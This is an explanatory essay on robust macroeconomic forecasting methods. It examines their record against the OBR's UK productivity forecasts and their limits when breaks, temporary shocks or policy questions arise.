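A single quarter's growth is a poor basis for a forecast several years ahead. Suppose random variation in quarterly productivity growth has a standard deviation of 0.6 points. A forecaster who extends the latest quarter's growth over the next 20 quarters multiplies that noise by 20, which gives a typical error of 12% in the forecast level of productivity. Extending the average of the last eight quarters instead cuts the error to about 4%.

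Martinez, Castle and Hendry (2022), in *Smooth robust multi-horizon forecasts*, therefore average recent values instead of using only the latest one. This keeps much of the forecasts' ability to adapt and reduces the noise, especially at long horizons. They report that averaging greatly reduced persistent errors in forecasts of UK productivity and of interest rates on ten-year US government bonds.

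An earlier test in Norway suggests why smoothing matters. Clements and Hendry describe how three economists compared the central bank's model with an unsmoothed robust method. When the economists forecast all 12 quarters at once, the bank's model was the most accurate and the robust method was the least accurate. When they split the same quarters into three periods and made new forecasts at the start of each, the robust method was the most accurate. Regular updating let it recover from shifts, whereas the long horizon magnified its noise.

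But an average reacts slowly. If productivity growth drops from 2% to 0.5%, a two-year average still shows 1.25% a year later. This delay made forecasts less accurate during the recession itself, according to the 2016 overview by Castle and colleagues, who forecast annual growth in UK output one quarter ahead from early 2008 to mid-2011. A simple autoregression had a root mean squared error of 1.65 points. Adding its last error to each forecast reduced this to 0.98. A robust method that averaged over four quarters did worse than the uncorrected autoregression (1.80 points), probably because output fell and then recovered too quickly for the average to follow. The test covers only 14 forecasts and uses figures published in July 2011 rather than those available at the time of each forecast.

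### The record on UK productivity

The OBR, Britain's official budget forecaster, publishes economic forecasts twice a year, and the Chancellor (the finance minister) adopts them as the government's own. Under the government's fiscal rules, the Chancellor has to show that borrowing and debt will stay within limits over the next five years. Faster productivity growth means more output and more tax revenue, so if the OBR overestimates it, the government appears to have more room for spending or tax cuts than it really has.

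In *Improving Forecasting Accuracy at the OBR*, a submission to Parliament's Treasury Committee, Castle, Hendry and Martinez (2026) compared the OBR's forecasts of output per hour with forecasts from their own method. Since 2010 the OBR's forecasts, which run from one quarter to five years ahead, had been persistently well above the outcomes. Each new forecast started near the current level and then climbed, as if productivity were about to grow at its pre-crisis rate again. American policymakers made a similar mistake by being slow to lower their estimate of longer-run growth.

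The critics' alternative, which they call a smooth random walk, averages over the previous two years. They compared root mean squared errors at each horizon up to 20 quarters.

| Period | Measure of productivity | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2010 to early 2020 | Old | Robust method substantially more accurate beyond about 5 quarters |
| Early 2010 to autumn 2025 | Old | Similar up to about 10 quarters, then increasingly in favour of the robust method |
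| Autumn 2022 to autumn 2025 | New | Similar to the longer period |

In November 2022, the OBR changed its productivity measure from output excluding oil and gas per hour worked to total GDP per hour worked. The submission makes the same switch and applies the robust method using only the data available at the time of each forecast, whereas the 2022 study had used revised figures for hours.

The comparison is the critics' own, and this account does not cover the OBR's reply.

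Including the later years doubled the horizon at which the robust method began to do better. The pandemic is the likely reason. Measured productivity jumped about during the lockdowns, and a two-year average still reflects such swings long after they have ended. The corrected data can't explain the change, because the submission uses the same data for the years before the pandemic and still finds a gain from about five quarters ahead.

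The gain is largest at long horizons, where there is the least evidence. The OBR publishes two forecasts a year, so only about ten of its five-year forecasts had reached their target dates by early 2020, and the periods they covered overlapped heavily. Fifteen years contain only three five-year periods that don't overlap. On the new measure, no five-year forecast has reached its target date yet.

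The test also covers essentially one mistake, the OBR's expectation that productivity growth would recover when it in fact stayed low. While growth stays low, almost any method that extends recent growth will beat a forecast of recovery. Comparing the robust method with other simple rules, such as the average growth rate since 2008, would show whether it has any special merit. The results since 2022 do support the method, because they mostly date from after its publication, when its inventors could no longer adjust it to fit the outcomes.

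The algebra shows how such forecasts can arise, and the chart shows that the OBR made them, but neither shows that the OBR's model was responsible. In *Why does the OBR keep making large forecasting errors?*, the same critics blame a system of equations that the Treasury first built in the 1970s. One shift can alter many of these equations, and economists may need years of data to re-estimate them. But the submission illustrates this argument with a single autoregression like the one above, not with the OBR's equations. It also notes that the OBR's staff adjust the model's forecasts by judgement. If the staff chose the path of productivity themselves, they could have made the same mistake with a different model.

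### Breaks that come after the forecast

A robust forecast made in 2007 would have missed the recession as badly as any other. Hendry shows that if a shift comes after the forecast, the robust version has the same bias as the original model and usually more noise. Clements and Hendry acknowledge this limitation, writing that they "do not claim prescience".

Forecasters can in principle predict a break, but according to the 2016 overview, several conditions must hold. The break has to be predictable from information available when the forecaster needs it, the forecasting model must already use that information, and the forecaster needs a workable way to choose the right version of the model. Even then, the forecast may not be accurate enough to be useful. Modelling a break while it is under way turned out little better than using a robust method.

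Recent work on British inflation has the same limitation. In *Could the Bank of England have avoided mis-forecasting UK inflation during 2021–24?* (2026), Castle, Doornik and Hendry show that forecasters can estimate a new trend from a run of large errors in the same direction. INET Oxford's *Bank of England mis-forecasts spur development of new methods* quotes Castle as saying that the forecasts are very accurate "other than immediately after each unmodelled shift". Those exceptions mattered a good deal because lockdowns, supply shortages and the war in Ukraine came in quick succession.

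### When the shock is temporary

A robust method can also react to a shift that hasn't happened. Suppose a series is steady at 100, but statisticians report 96 by mistake and correct it later. With r = 0.8, the ordinary model forecasts 96.8 for the next period. The robust version adds the last error of −4 and forecasts 92.8. The true value is still 100, so the adjustment more than doubles the forecast error. With only one new figure, a forecaster cannot tell a break from a measurement error, and the two require opposite adjustments. The risk is greatest in a recession, when early output figures are least reliable.

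In the American recovery, forecasting each year's growth from the average of the two preceding years would have failed at first but done well later. On the Bureau of Labor Statistics index, output fell by an average of 1.4% a year over 2008 and 2009. Extending that average would have meant forecasting another fall for 2010, when output grew by 2.6%. For 2012 to 2016, the same method would have had an average error close to zero.

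Federal Reserve policymakers made their first forecasts much further ahead, so that comparison isn't fair to them. Even if the forecasts for 2014 to 2016 had used growth from two years earlier (2010 and 2011 for 2014, for example), they would have been about 0.3 points too low on average, whereas policymakers' first forecasts for 2010 to 2016 were 1.3 points too high. This calculation uses revised data, though, and nobody in early 2012 could have known that the rule had just become safe to use.

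In the 2016 overview, robust versions of the models forecast British unemployment for 2009 to 2014 less accurately than the originals did. One model's error rose from 0.90 to 1.10 points, and another's from 1.08 to 1.37. Simple robust methods did help in two earlier periods when unemployment had shifted, 1944 to 1949 and 1975 to 1980.

In the early 1990s British output fell by 2% and unemployment rose from 7% to 10%. In 2008 and 2009 output fell by 6%, but unemployment rose only from 5.5% to 8%. Employers kept far more workers than the fall in output would once have implied, so output per worker dropped. Forecasters who got unemployment about right could therefore still be badly wrong about output.

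### Models that adapt without help

Forecasters may not always need a special method, because re-estimating an ordinary model can have a similar effect. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2024), in *Improving models and forecasts after equilibrium-mean shifts*, fitted an autoregression to monthly UK output for 2019 and 2020, a period that included the largest fall on record. The model described those two years very poorly but forecast the next 18 months well. When they added variables to capture the breaks, it fitted the past much better but forecast very badly.

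When a model leaves out a break, the estimate of r tends to drift towards 1, because a higher r partly makes up for the gap between the old mean and the new one. This moves the model's forecasts closer to no change. In the first example, raising r from 0.8 to 0.95 would cut the average four-period error from 3.0 to 0.9, even if nobody had noticed the break. Castle and colleagues improved the version with break variables by also letting the feedback change at each break.

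Using only recent data is not a safe substitute. *SynForecast* (2026) generated 300 artificial monthly series and added a single large shift to each. A neural network that used only the last 18 months forecast well when the shift was older than that, but badly when it fell inside that window. A method that smoothed over the whole history did far better when the shift was six months old. In a wider comparison on 60 real macroeconomic series, Bauwens, Koop and colleagues (2011) found breaks in the vast majority, but no method that consistently forecast best after them.

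### Forecasting without explaining

Robust forecasts adapt to a shift without identifying its cause, so they are no more useful for guiding policy than the simple average that rivalled the New York Fed's model. A two-year average of British productivity growth would be equally accurate whether the shift occurred because firms invested too little, damaged banks kept weak firms alive, or statisticians missed part of output.

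Clements and Hendry accept this, and warn against choosing a model for policy because it forecasts well. They add that a model can forecast badly after a shift and still correctly estimate the effects of policy. The OBR could therefore take its productivity forecast from a robust method and keep using its existing model to estimate the effects of a tax cut.
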